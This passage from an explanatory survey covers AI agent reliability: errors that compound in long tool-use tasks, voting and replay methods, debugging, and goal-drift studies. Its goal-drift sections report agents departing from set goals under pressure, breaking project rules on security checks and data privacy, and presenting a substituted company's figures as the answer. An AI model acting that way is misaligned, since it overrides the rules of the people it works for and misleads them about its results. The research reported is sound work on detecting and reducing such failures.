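In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked for a similar effect in realistic tasks, using runs from the Toolathlon benchmark. Toolathlon has 604 tools from applications such as Gmail and Notion, and its tasks take about 20 turns of tool calls each. It includes three runs by each of 22 models on 108 tasks. Lee selected the 515 combinations of model and task in which some runs succeeded and others failed. Because the runs within a combination share the same model and task, differences in model ability or task difficulty can't explain why some failed.

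For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used, leaving out runs by models from the same family. A run's adherence is the number of tools that appear in both the run and the list, divided by the number that appear in either. If the list has five tools and a run uses four of them plus one other, its adherence is 4/6, or 0.67. Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed runs by the same model on the same task.

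The gap was 0.012 halfway through the runs, too small to distinguish from chance, and in this comparison it reached 0.039 by the end. When an agent called a tool outside the list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside the list too. Lee concludes that agents drift gradually from the path to a solution and that each deviation encourages another, which rules out a single bad decision near the start as the explanation.

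The data fit that account, but they also fit others. An agent that runs into an obstacle may try unusual tools because it is already failing. Deviations also followed one another in successful runs, where the increase was 20.7 points, against 24.7 in failed runs. Much of the pattern may therefore reflect ordinary work, since an agent that opens an unusual tool often needs it several times. The measure also can't detect a wrong decision carried out with the right tools. If the lamp agent cancels order 1041 with the usual cancellation tool, its adherence is perfect, although it made the decisive mistake before the call.

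Lee estimates that restarting the lowest-adherence third of runs three-quarters of the way through would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%, but nobody has tried it. The estimate assumes that restarted runs would follow the path as closely as successful runs do, and that following it causes success. It also covers only tasks with mixed results, which excludes the 65% of all combinations where the model failed all three runs.

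### Longer tasks and more steps

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) varied task length directly. They built 396 tasks, 33 for each combination of three domains and four lengths, and ran ten openly available models three times on each task. They recorded whether each run fully succeeded and also gave it a partial score from 0 to 1, the weighted share of subtasks completed. The table shows averages over the ten models with a standard agent loop.

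| Human time | Full success | Partial score, software | Partial score, web research | Partial score, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 120 minutes | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Software tasks became much harder as they got longer, while document tasks hardly changed in difficulty. One reason is that the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent takes. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. This fits the compounding model, in which reliability depends on the number of chances to fail.

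Khanal and colleagues go further and claim that reliability falls faster than independent errors would predict, but the results across all ten models don't support this. They take the long tasks to be about four times as long as the short ones, so independent errors would lower a model's success rate from p to p⁴. Qwen3 30B did worse than this predicts, with 22.2% against 33.0%. But eight of the ten models did better, including DeepSeek V3, with 84.8% against 74.5%. The average success rate also didn't fall between the two longest groups of tasks. Like METR's curve, these averages mix hard and easy tasks, so they can't show whether errors build up within a single run.

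Their other evidence for such a build-up is that as tasks got longer, more runs failed before finishing the first subtask. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. But errors had little time to accumulate before these failures, which suggests that the long tasks were harder from the start.

Khanal and colleagues also try to detect when an agent stops working coherently, which they call a meltdown. Their test measures how evenly an agent's last five calls are spread over different tools. DeepSeek V3 crossed the meltdown threshold in 19% of its runs on the longest tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, although these were two of the best models. Khanal and colleagues suggest that strong models attempt more ambitious plans, which sometimes spiral out of control. A simpler explanation is that the test detects varied tool use. An agent stuck repeating one command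 would never trigger it, because five calls exceed the threshold only if they use at least four different tools. An agent might use that many when it searches, reads, edits and runs a program.

Giving the agent a notebook didn't help. In half the runs, the agent could save notes that the software then added to every later prompt. On the two longest groups of tasks, this lowered six models' partial scores and left the other four about the same. The researchers attribute this to the extra steps and text. A wrong note would also stay in the prompt for the rest of the run, but they didn't test whether this happened.

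They recommend dividing long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each, which they expect to raise success toward the rate for short tasks. Division alone can't do that, because the agent still has to succeed at every piece. If DeepSeek V3 succeeds on 92.9% of short tasks, it completes four in a row only 74.5% of the time, less than the 79.8% it achieved on the longest tasks undivided. Any gain has to come from catching errors between the pieces.

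### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) took this approach to an extreme. Its system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, the chance of finishing without an error would be practically zero.

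MAKER assigns each move to a separate agent and asks for it several times. In the version that solved the puzzle with the simplest form of voting, the first move to receive three votes wins. Suppose each answer is right 99.9% of the time, errors are independent, and all wrong answers agree, which is the worst case. A wrong move then wins about once in 100 million moves, and the chance of a flawless solution is about 99%. At 99% accuracy per answer, a wrong move would win about once in 100,000 moves, and the full solution would contain around ten errors. Voting therefore works only if the model already gets each step right almost every time.

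Most moves needed only three answers to reach a decision, and the number still undecided then fell exponentially with each further round. A few moves took notably more rounds than the rest, which suggests that errors on those moves weren't independent. To deal with this, Meyerson and colleagues also discard answers that show signs of trouble, a step they call red-flagging.

The method works partly because a known rule determines every move in the puzzle, so the agents don't have to plan along the way. A short description of the current position also contains everything an agent needs, so it never has to read a history of earlier mistakes. Each position has one right move, so correct answers match exactly and a program can count them. Finally, the agents can vote on each move before it takes effect.

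Few office or programming tasks are like this. Two correct patches for the same bug rarely match word for word, and a model can also make mistakes when deciding how to divide a project into steps. Voting only at the end of a long sequence helps little. When Sinha and colleagues had models add up many numbers in a single turn and took a majority vote on the totals, the models could handle only slightly longer sequences. By the end, most attempts may already contain an error.

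### Why a deterministic model repeats a cascade

After a model makes a mistake, the input to each later call contains that mistake. Suppose a deterministic model misidentifies an order in its third output. If the tools respond the same way in a rerun, the model makes the same error again, and any effect the error had on later steps is repeated too.

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. Three freshly sampled attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 75%, but three identical attempts leave it at 37%. For the same reason, a system like MAKER can run on a deterministic server only if it gives each vote its own seed.

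The lamp agent's developer can stop the cascade by changing what the model reads before it writes the note. For example, the order tool could return the time of each purchase, so that the agent can identify which lamp the customer bought second.

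## Why do agents end up pursuing something other than the task they were given?

The lamp agent cancelled the wrong order because it misidentified the duplicate. This is an example of goal divergence, in which an agent's working understanding of its task differs from what the user asked for, either from the start or from some point during the run.

Fixed arithmetic can't correct such a mistake, because the right reading depends on what the customer meant, and the server receives only the words in the prompt.

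### Four routes to a different task

An agent can misinterpret an ambiguous request at the first step. Suppose a manager wants repeated entries merged and asks an agent to "clean up the old customer list". The agent finds two lists, takes "clean up" to mean "delete", removes the older file and reports success.

An agent can also replace a missing item with a plausible substitute. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (Roig, 2025) describes runs in which the agent was asked for figures about a particular company. It searched the database, found that the company wasn't there, chose one with a similar name and reported that company's figures.

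Sometimes the agent starts on the right task, but an instruction loses influence as the context grows or when the software summarizes it. Suppose a user tells a coding agent not to edit a project's database scripts. After 60 tool calls, the software replaces the history with a summary that lists the edited files and failing tests but omits the restriction. The agent then edits a database script to make a test pass. Details given early are easy to lose this way. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) reports that in about half of conversations, part of the user's request appeared only in messages before the last one.

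Finally, a subgoal or outside pressure can displace the original aim. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) simulated an investment agent whose aim was to reduce emissions. The agent was told to make profits first, until the fund reached a certain size. After that point, some agents kept the high-emission stocks they had bought for profit.

### Committing early to a wrong reading

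Many requests are ambiguous because people don't give every detail at once. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when details arrive gradually. They took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks, including programming, database and math problems, and split each into pieces. In one problem, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

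Across 15 models, scores were on average 39% lower when the information arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived all at once. The models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces in a single message, so splitting the text wasn't itself the problem. In a smaller test with two models, spreading the information over just two messages lowered scores.

Laban and colleagues found that models often offer a complete solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then keep building on that solution even after the user supplies the missing facts. The models also give too much weight to the first and last messages, and their long replies introduce further assumptions. The two reasoning models in the test did no better than the others.

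Most of the decline in performance came from inconsistency. The researchers ran ten conversations per instruction and compared the 90th-percentile score with the 10th. The 90th-percentile score fell by only 16%, but the gap between the two more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still solve the problem if they didn't make a mistake early on.

Setting the temperature to zero helped little. GPT-4o's gap was 2.8 points when it received all the information at once, but 29.7 points when the information arrived in pieces, even with the simulated user also at temperature zero.

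The models in this study are no longer current. Laban and colleagues think their simulation underestimates the problem, since every conversation ended with all the necessary information. But their simulated user only supplied the next piece of information, while a real user might object to a wrong assumption as soon as it appeared.

### Substitutes and distractions in 900 runs

Roig read 900 agent runs by hand, 30 for each combination of three models and ten office tasks. The models were Granite 4 Small, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1, and the tasks involved creating files, extracting text, analyzing spreadsheets and querying databases.

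In a task with six database questions, the expected answer was 0 if a company was missing from the database. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.1 sometimes substituted a company with a similar name, and in some runs the agent dropped the company from the query and counted all companies. The agents often mentioned the substitution in their reasoning, but someone who read only the answer file would have seen an ordinary number. Roig suspects that training models to be helpful causes this behavior, which is plausible but can't be tested by reading the runs.

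Irrelevant data also misled the agents. In one task, the agent needed only three of the database's six tables. One column already contained the revenue from each order, but in 10 of 30 runs DeepSeek V3.1 multiplied that revenue by a price from one of the unneeded tables. The other two models made the same mistake. In another task, Llama 4 Maverick looked up its current working directory while fixing an error and began creating folders there, although the instructions gave the full path to a different location.

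Some of the failures are debatable. When a question asked about the "East" region, DeepSeek V3.1 included Northeast and Southeast, as many people would, but the answer key required an exact match. Roig also gives few counts for individual patterns, so the study is better evidence of how agents depart from their task than of how often they do.

### Goal drift in a trading simulation

Arike and colleagues studied agents that begin with a clear goal. Each agent manages an investment fund, and its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the conversation) tells it either to maximize profits or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step represents three months, in which the agent reads the news, checks prices and trades. Every stock serves one goal at the expense of the other, so the agent's purchases show which goal it is following.

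In one setting, the agent faced 30 quarters of pressure toward the other goal. News articles described competitors' success, and investors complained by email about the fund's direction, but no one directly ordered the agent to change its goal. In another setting, the agent first pursued profit as a temporary goal for 2 to 64 quarters, then had to recognize when to return to reducing emissions. A third setting combined the two.

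The researchers scored drift against a baseline run, in which the agent had the same goal but no pressure and no earlier investments. For drift by action, let φ be the share of the available money that the agent invests in stocks that match its goal:

drift by action = φ(baseline) − φ(test).

If the agent invests 80% of its money in line with the goal in the baseline run and 60% in the test, it scores 0.2. Drift by inaction applies when the agent fails to sell what it bought for the temporary goal. With ψ as the share of the final portfolio in such stocks,

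drift by inaction = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline).

Negative results count as zero, and the maximum is 1. Each score is an average over 20 random seeds.

All four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, drifted under pressure when the prompt only named the goal. Drift-by-action scores were 0.51 to 0.93 with profit as the goal and 0.25 to 0.37 with emissions as the goal. The two stronger models drifted most from the profit goal. Pressure worked best when it appealed to the agent's helpfulness, for example by arguing that higher returns would help pension funds.

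A more forceful prompt, which called the goal the agent's "one and only goal", almost eliminated drift under pressure alone but was less effective when the agent had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs with a switch, but after 64 quarters and with added pressure, it scored 0.72 for failing to sell the old ones. Drift by inaction was generally larger than drift by action.

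Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift after a switch. When they replaced the temporary phase with an equally long stretch of one repeated token, agents drifted much less in nearly all cases, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause. When they kept the portfolio but deleted the history, drift no longer increased with the length of the temporary phase, so the size of the portfolio wasn't the main cause either.

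They conclude that agents mainly imitate the pattern of their earlier actions. In a further test, they replaced those actions with meaningless text, and drift scores rose with the amount of text. But an agent that copies nonsense can't call its tools, so it gets a high drift score without adopting another goal. Most of the correlations also weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the result only suggestive. Deleting the history gave better evidence that the earlier actions matter, and that evidence fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that models make more errors after reading their own errors.

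### Has drift fallen in newer models?

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Through 30 quarters of pressure, all of them showed almost no drift, while GPT-4o mini still drifted. The newer models clearly improve on GPT-4o mini, but it was the only one of the original four models in the new test. The prompt was also more explicit than the original ones, and more explicit wording had already made a large difference in 2025. It is therefore unclear how much the newer models improve on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

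The drift returned when the newer models took over from an agent that had already drifted from its goal. Menon and colleagues let GPT-4o mini run for 30 quarters, then gave its history to another model for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but didn't fully act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. After a longer history that included a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 returned to the right one. The others put new money into the right stocks but kept the old holdings.

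These results depend on the setting. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, in which the agent had to treat insured patients before uninsured ones while messages and patient deaths put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. In this setting, most models that inherited a bad history recovered. The researchers suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but shorter runs or the models' own preferences could also explain the difference.

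*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found substantial drift in coding agents under pressure. The researchers gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a project rule and then 12 programming requests in random order, with comments in the code that argued against the rule. One rule required the agent to export customer records without anonymizing them, under an authorized agreement.

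The increase was largest under a rule that GPT-5 mini should save time by skipping a security check. Its rate of deliberate violations rose from 0% at the start to 100% by the ninth request. The requests were in random order, so the rise wasn't caused by harder requests at the end. However, the agent had read more comments by then, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of a longer context and repeated pressure.

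GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly broke rules that conflicted with security or privacy and followed rules that supported them. In one experiment, Grok Code Fast 1 instead broke a privacy rule, exporting personal data after comments argued that the data would be more useful that way.

### Drift, weak instruction following or a vague task?

When an agent deviates from its task, its goal may have changed, it may never have followed the instruction reliably, or the instruction may have allowed what it did. Different observations would support each explanation.

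| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The task was underspecified | Adding the missing detail removes the error | Menon and colleagues: GPT-5-mini followed the goal perfectly once the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held |
| The agent follows instructions poorly | It breaks the rule from the start, with no history or pressure | Menon and colleagues: Gemini 2.5 Flash followed a user message that contradicted the system prompt |
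| The goal drifted | It keeps the rule at first, breaks it later, and keeps it again when the history is gone | Arike and colleagues: drift no longer grew with the temporary phase after they deleted the history |

Menon and colleagues conclude that a model's obedience to the system prompt in a direct conflict is a poor predictor of its resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B was among the best at obeying the system prompt over a contradictory user message, yet it readily continued another agent's drift.

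The coding experiment is harder to classify. Some of the comments claimed legal authority and ordered developers to stop doing what the project rule required. Saebo and colleagues count obeying such a comment as a violation, but a human programmer might also hesitate to follow the rule after reading it. The agent may have kept track of the rule but decided that the comment had more authority. Giving the agent the strongest comment at the first request, with no history, would help to distinguish that decision from losing track of the rule.

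In conversations, the experimenter also has to know when the user has supplied enough information. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a benchmark of 423 conversations that labels each user message by whether the task can be solved yet. In about a fifth of the conversations, the user gives all the necessary information early, so a model can't rely on the number of messages to tell when it has enough. Once the task can be solved, a wrong answer can't be due to missing information, but it may still be due to an assumption the model made earlier.

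### What helps

Stating the goal more explicitly reduced drift under pressure in all four original trading agents. Among newer models that inherited a bad history, GPT-5-mini improved most, several others changed little, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly worse.

Restating the request during a conversation also helps, but only partly. Laban and colleagues tested this with two models on four of their tasks.

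| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

A final restatement recovered about half of the loss, but it requires knowing which message will be last. Repeating everything in every message avoids that problem and recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. In both cases, the model's earlier wrong answers remained in the context. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to collect their requirements in one message and start a new conversation. The scores in the first row support this, provided that message is complete.

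Asking for clarification could prevent a wrong assumption from entering the context. The models in Laban's test were free to ask questions but often attempted an answer too soon. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports training five small models to wait until they had enough information, then answer as if they had received it all at once. The study calls the problem of underspecified conversations "largely closeable" by this method. It used simulated conversations, so it doesn't establish that an agent would stop and ask before deleting a file. Someone also has to be available to reply, and an agent that runs overnight may have no one to ask.

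A developer can check code against a written specification without asking anyone, if its rules are precise enough. Saebo and colleagues detected violations with a program that searched the code for particular text, such as the setting that turns anonymization on or off. They used the program only to measure drift, but a developer could run the same check before accepting an agent's changes.

Success rates in Roig's tasks were much higher with specific written instructions. On one database task, Granite 4 Small succeeded in 13 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when instructed to inspect the database's structure first. On the task with missing companies, DeepSeek V3.1's success rate rose from 52.9% to 87.5% with a similar hint, which added that the answer should be 0 if a company wasn't in the database. Most of the remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the hint didn't cover.

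## How does a failure that repeats help with debugging?

Roig could compare many runs with and without each hint, but a developer often has only one failed run and must work out what caused the failure and whether it will happen again.

A repeatable failure recurs when the developer reruns the agent with the same inputs, seed and configuration. This helps the developer find the cause by reproducing the mistake and changing one thing at a time. A systematic failure recurs in fresh samples and with reworded requests, which helps the developer predict how often other users will encounter it.

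Suppose the lamp agent samples its outputs on a deterministic server. The developer restores the database and reruns the agent with the original seed, and the agent cancels order 1041 again. The failure is repeatable, but it could still be specific to that seed. If 14 of 20 runs with new seeds also cancel 1041, and rewording the request makes little difference, the failure is systematic. On a hosted service, the failure could be systematic without being repeatable, since the agent might cancel 1041 in most runs but take different steps each time.

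Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested for systematic failures among agents that did back-office work for a simulated online shop. When an agent failed a task, they reran the task twice from the start and called the failure systematic if at least two of the three runs failed. Of the 124 failures they retried, 78 met this standard.

### What to record

Debugging starts with the record of the failed run, which is often incomplete. An engineer writing on HackerNoon describes a user who sent in a screenshot of a nonsensical answer. The engineer confirmed from the logs that the system had produced it, but the same prompt, model and parameters now gave a completely different response. The engineer's solution, part of a toolkit promoted in the article, saves the full prompt, its version, the model requested and the model that answered. The example record omits the temperature and seed,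 which a developer would also need to repeat a sampled answer.

An agent requires a longer record, because each step depends on the earlier ones and on the state of its tools.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The exact tokens of every prompt | Templates change, and some insert the date |
| The model requested, the model used, the seed and the sampling settings | A service may send the request to a different model |
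| Hardware, number formats and software versions | They affect rounding |
| Every model output | The developer can replay the run without calling the model |
| Every tool call and result, in order of arrival | Calls made at the same time may finish in a different order |
| The state of files, databases and browsers before each step | The developer can restart the run from the middle |
| The final state and the check that it failed | The developer can apply the same check to later runs |

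Restarting a failed run requires more than a transcript of it. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to restart failed runs from published collections, but the logs contained only the agents' messages, so they had to run the tasks again and save a checkpoint at every step.

### Replaying the run

A developer can replay the run by feeding the recorded model and tool outputs back into the agent's code. This works even if the model server isn't deterministic, because the replay doesn't call the model. The developer can pause at any step and read what the model had in its context.

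The recording is valid only while the agent takes the recorded actions. Suppose the developer corrects the agent's note to name 1042 as the duplicate, and the agent then cancels 1042. The next recorded result confirms the cancellation of 1041. If the debugger returned that result, the model would read about a cancellation it hadn't requested, and the rest of the run would be meaningless. From the first changed action onward, the tools have to run again, starting from the state they were in at that moment.

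Replaying a run up to a chosen step is straightforward in a simulated environment. Canale and Soulis repeat all the recorded actions up to that step and check that every result matches the original byte for byte before they change anything. Real tools are harder to rerun because a developer can't refund a customer 20 times or take back an email. The developer needs a copy of the database and stand-ins for the payment and email systems. *Causal Agent Replay* (Jaineet Shah, 2026; not the consultant mentioned earlier) leaves tools with side effects out of scope for this reason.

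Before changing anything, the developer should also re-execute the model from the checkpoint to see whether the run repeats. It should repeat if the server is deterministic and the tools have been restored. On other servers, Shah's software reports how often the re-executed actions match the recorded ones. Shah found that the actions matched exactly for a local model with a fixed seed, handling one request at a time.

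### Finding the first wrong step

In the lamp agent's run, cancelling order 1041 caused the harm, but the agent made the decisive mistake one step earlier, when it wrongly noted that 1041 was the duplicate. Such a mistake raises no error message. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the consequences of a bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could find the mistake that caused a failure in systems of several cooperating agents. They call an error decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and they look for the earliest decisive error. Three experts spent 84 hours labeling the responsible agent and step in 184 failures, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

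The best method for finding the responsible agent gave GPT-4o the whole log at once and was right in 53.5% of cases. The best method for finding the responsible step showed GPT-4o the log one step at a time and was right in 14.2% of cases. Random guessing would have found the right step in about 12% of cases, averaged the same way, so 14.2% is barely better than chance. For the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

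Uncertain labels are part of the problem. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the cases and considered the labels uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. Many runs contained several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake, and different changes could each repair the same run. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise attributes the low scores to benchmarks that accept only one cause.

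A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this uncertainty because its failures were created deliberately. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. They collected 12,326 failures with known causes. Inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones agents make on their own.

### Changing one thing

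The developer suspects that the agent misread the order list because the list contained no purchase times. To test this, the developer restores the state before the note, adds the times to the recorded list and lets the agent continue. If the agent now cancels 1042, the suspicion may be right, but a sampling agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. The developer therefore needs a control in which the agent continues from the same point with the original list. If 19 of 20 runs succeed with the times and 6 of 20 without them, the change raised the success rate by 65 percentage points.

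Ma and colleagues automated the first half of this test. A model proposed which step was faulty and rewrote the plan or instruction there, and the agents continued from that step three times. The reruns succeeded 18% of the time on two sets of web research tasks, 28% on an easier set and 49% on math problems. These rates include any reruns that would have succeeded without the change.

On the three sets of web tasks, the reruns confirmed 15% to 35% of the suspected causes and refuted 14% to 24%. One refuted diagnosis from the model was that an agent hadn't found a file, when the agent had already opened it. Most of the other tests were inconclusive, often because the agent couldn't carry out the new instruction. One agent had to jump to the bottom of a web page but could only scroll a screen at a time. After the researchers gave it a tool for jumping to the bottom, the method could repair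 that run.

Canale and Soulis added the control. They gave 13 current models the records of 62 systematic failures, averaging 66 steps, and asked each model to replace a single action. The original agent then continued five times with the replacement and, as the control, five times with its own action at the same step. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 40 to 63). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 42.9, and the lowest score was 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. When the researchers restarted the agents at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the runs succeeded, so without a control, many useless fixes would have appeared to work.

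In one of the 62 failures, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and the only fault in the final state was a missing or incomplete email. The models proposed these changes:

| Change | Successes with the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a better email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a better email (two models) | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
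| Step 34: look up one of the orders (two models) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a different order (one model) | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount (one model) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last change introduced a new error, since the original refund was correct. The table also shows why the control has to start at the same step. An agent that restarts at step 42 gets another chance to write the email, but the control at step 43 sends the faulty email again.

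The experiment shows whether a change works, but not necessarily what originally caused the failure. A better email at step 43 repairs the run even if the agent left out the details because of something it read much earlier. The diagnoses also vary. When GPT-6 Luna examined the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of them.

Shah instead locates the cause by rerunning the agent from each step without correcting anything. Suppose the lamp agent writes the correct note in 30% of samples. If it restarts just before writing the note, 30% of runs succeed. The same share succeed if it restarts before listing the orders, because it then writes a new note too. None succeed if it restarts after the note. An early step can therefore appear to be the cause when it isn't, so Shah selects the latest step from which rerunning still makes a measurable difference. The method found the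 right step in a small simulated model with a known cause, but Shah reports no accuracy figures for real agent failures.

### Testing the fix on fresh samples

A fix that works from one checkpoint has to work in other runs too. The lamp agent's developer would install the new order tool, start the agent from the beginning with new seeds, and vary the request: "I clicked twice", "cancel the second lamp", "I only wanted one". The developer should also vary the orders, because the agent may still guess if a customer orders twice within the same minute and the tool shows times only to the minute.

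These tests should use the agent that will run in production, with its normal settings. A greedy run may be easy to repeat, but it doesn't show how an agent that normally samples will behave. In *Repairs for Whom?*, Liao and Liang (2026) collected failures from small agents running at temperature 0.7 and compared ways of choosing between possible single-step fixes. In a simulated household, choosing based on one greedy run per fix led to a success rate 8 to 13 percentage points lower than choosing based on five sampled runs.

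Using a stronger model to choose a fix was worse. When Qwen2.5-14B tested fixes for Qwen2.5-7B, the loss was 25 points. The larger model sometimes succeeded without any fix, so its runs couldn't show which fix the smaller one needed. The loss depends on the task. It was only 3 points on customer-service tasks, where choosing with the agent's own runs beat a random choice by only 10 points.

### When fresh runs agree

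Fresh runs also help before anyone knows an answer is wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents, for 8,000 runs. The table compares questions on which a model followed at most two different sequences of actions with those on which it followed four or more.

| Model | Accuracy with at most two sequences | Accuracy with four or more |
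|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% |

After Mehta controlled for the difficulty of the questions, the relationship was weaker for three models and disappeared for Claude.

Using disagreement between runs as a warning helped more than taking a vote. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it to between 87% and 88% for three of the models, but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini gained only about one point.

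Agreement between runs can't reveal a systematic error. Of the 61 consistent cases on the hardest questions, the scoring marked 52 wrong. A single annotator judged about 30% of these to be correct answers in a different form, such as "Kelly Osbourne" instead of "Kelly Lee Osbourne". With a more lenient scoring rule, consistent runs were more accurate than inconsistent ones even on the hardest questions, so the reversal described earlier came from the scoring. The proportion of errors is also high partly because Mehta defined hard questions as those with an average accuracy below 40%.

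### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is systematic. They generally ran each model at least 30 times per task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely the results scatter around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

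For programming tasks, the researchers recorded which tests each patch passed. If a patch passes a particular test with probability p, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence for a single test, which is the variance divided by the average squared error, is therefore p. It is 0 for a test that the agent always fails and 0.9 for one that it fails in one run out of ten.

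Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on multiple-choice and safety questions, and some of them on SWE-bench. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Longer tasks are usually harder, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task, and variance still made up a larger share of the error in longer runs, although average scores were similar. The study didn't examine why. The extra length might cause the erratic behavior, or it might result from the agent already being confused.

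A fresh run of a long task is therefore less likely to reproduce the original failure, which makes the record of that failure more valuable. Failures may also be harder to reproduce with better agents. Canale and Soulis tried to collect systematic failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed 92% of one set of tasks on the first attempt. They found only three, and when they restarted those runs, the agent succeeded 60% to 80% of the time.

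The two kinds of error need different remedies. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each multiple-choice question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. This fits Mehta's results, in which voting helped little and 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where it was consistent, compared with 25% for Llama, which gained the most from voting. A systematic error requires a change to the model, the instructions or the tools.

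### Fixes that only change the path

Freezing an agent removes all variation between its runs, so every failure looks systematic, even one that occurs with only one seed in a hundred. A developer who works with a single frozen run can easily mistake a change that happens to avoid the failure for a fix.

Suppose an agent fails in 30% of runs, and the developer can replay one of the failures exactly. Any edit to the prompt, even swapping two unrelated sentences, can change the rest of the run. If the edited run is as likely to fail as any other, it has a 70% chance of succeeding, and the edit will look like a fix. To check for this, the developer can try several edits that shouldn't matter. If they make the run succeed as often as the proposed fix does, the fix probably doesn't make the agent more reliable.

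The same problem affects regression tests, which check that an old failure hasn't returned. Replaying the recorded model outputs is a good regression test for the code around the model, such as the order tool and the program that reads the model's tool calls. It gives the same result every time and takes little compute, but it doesn't test the model. Re-executing the model with one fixed seed tests it on only one path, so the test could pass every day whether the agent succeeds in 55% of runs or 99%. When an unrelated edit makes the test fail, the developer may blame the edit for a weakness the agent already had.

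A better test is to run the agent with a fixed list of many seeds and several wordings, and count the failures. A small change in the count after an edit can still be due to chance, as in the 100-task example.

Even passing every run is limited evidence of reliability. An agent that fails in 10% of runs still has a 12% chance of passing 20 independent runs in a row. Thirty passes in a row rule out a failure rate above about 10% with 95% confidence, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300.

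## What can an auditor learn by rerunning a model?

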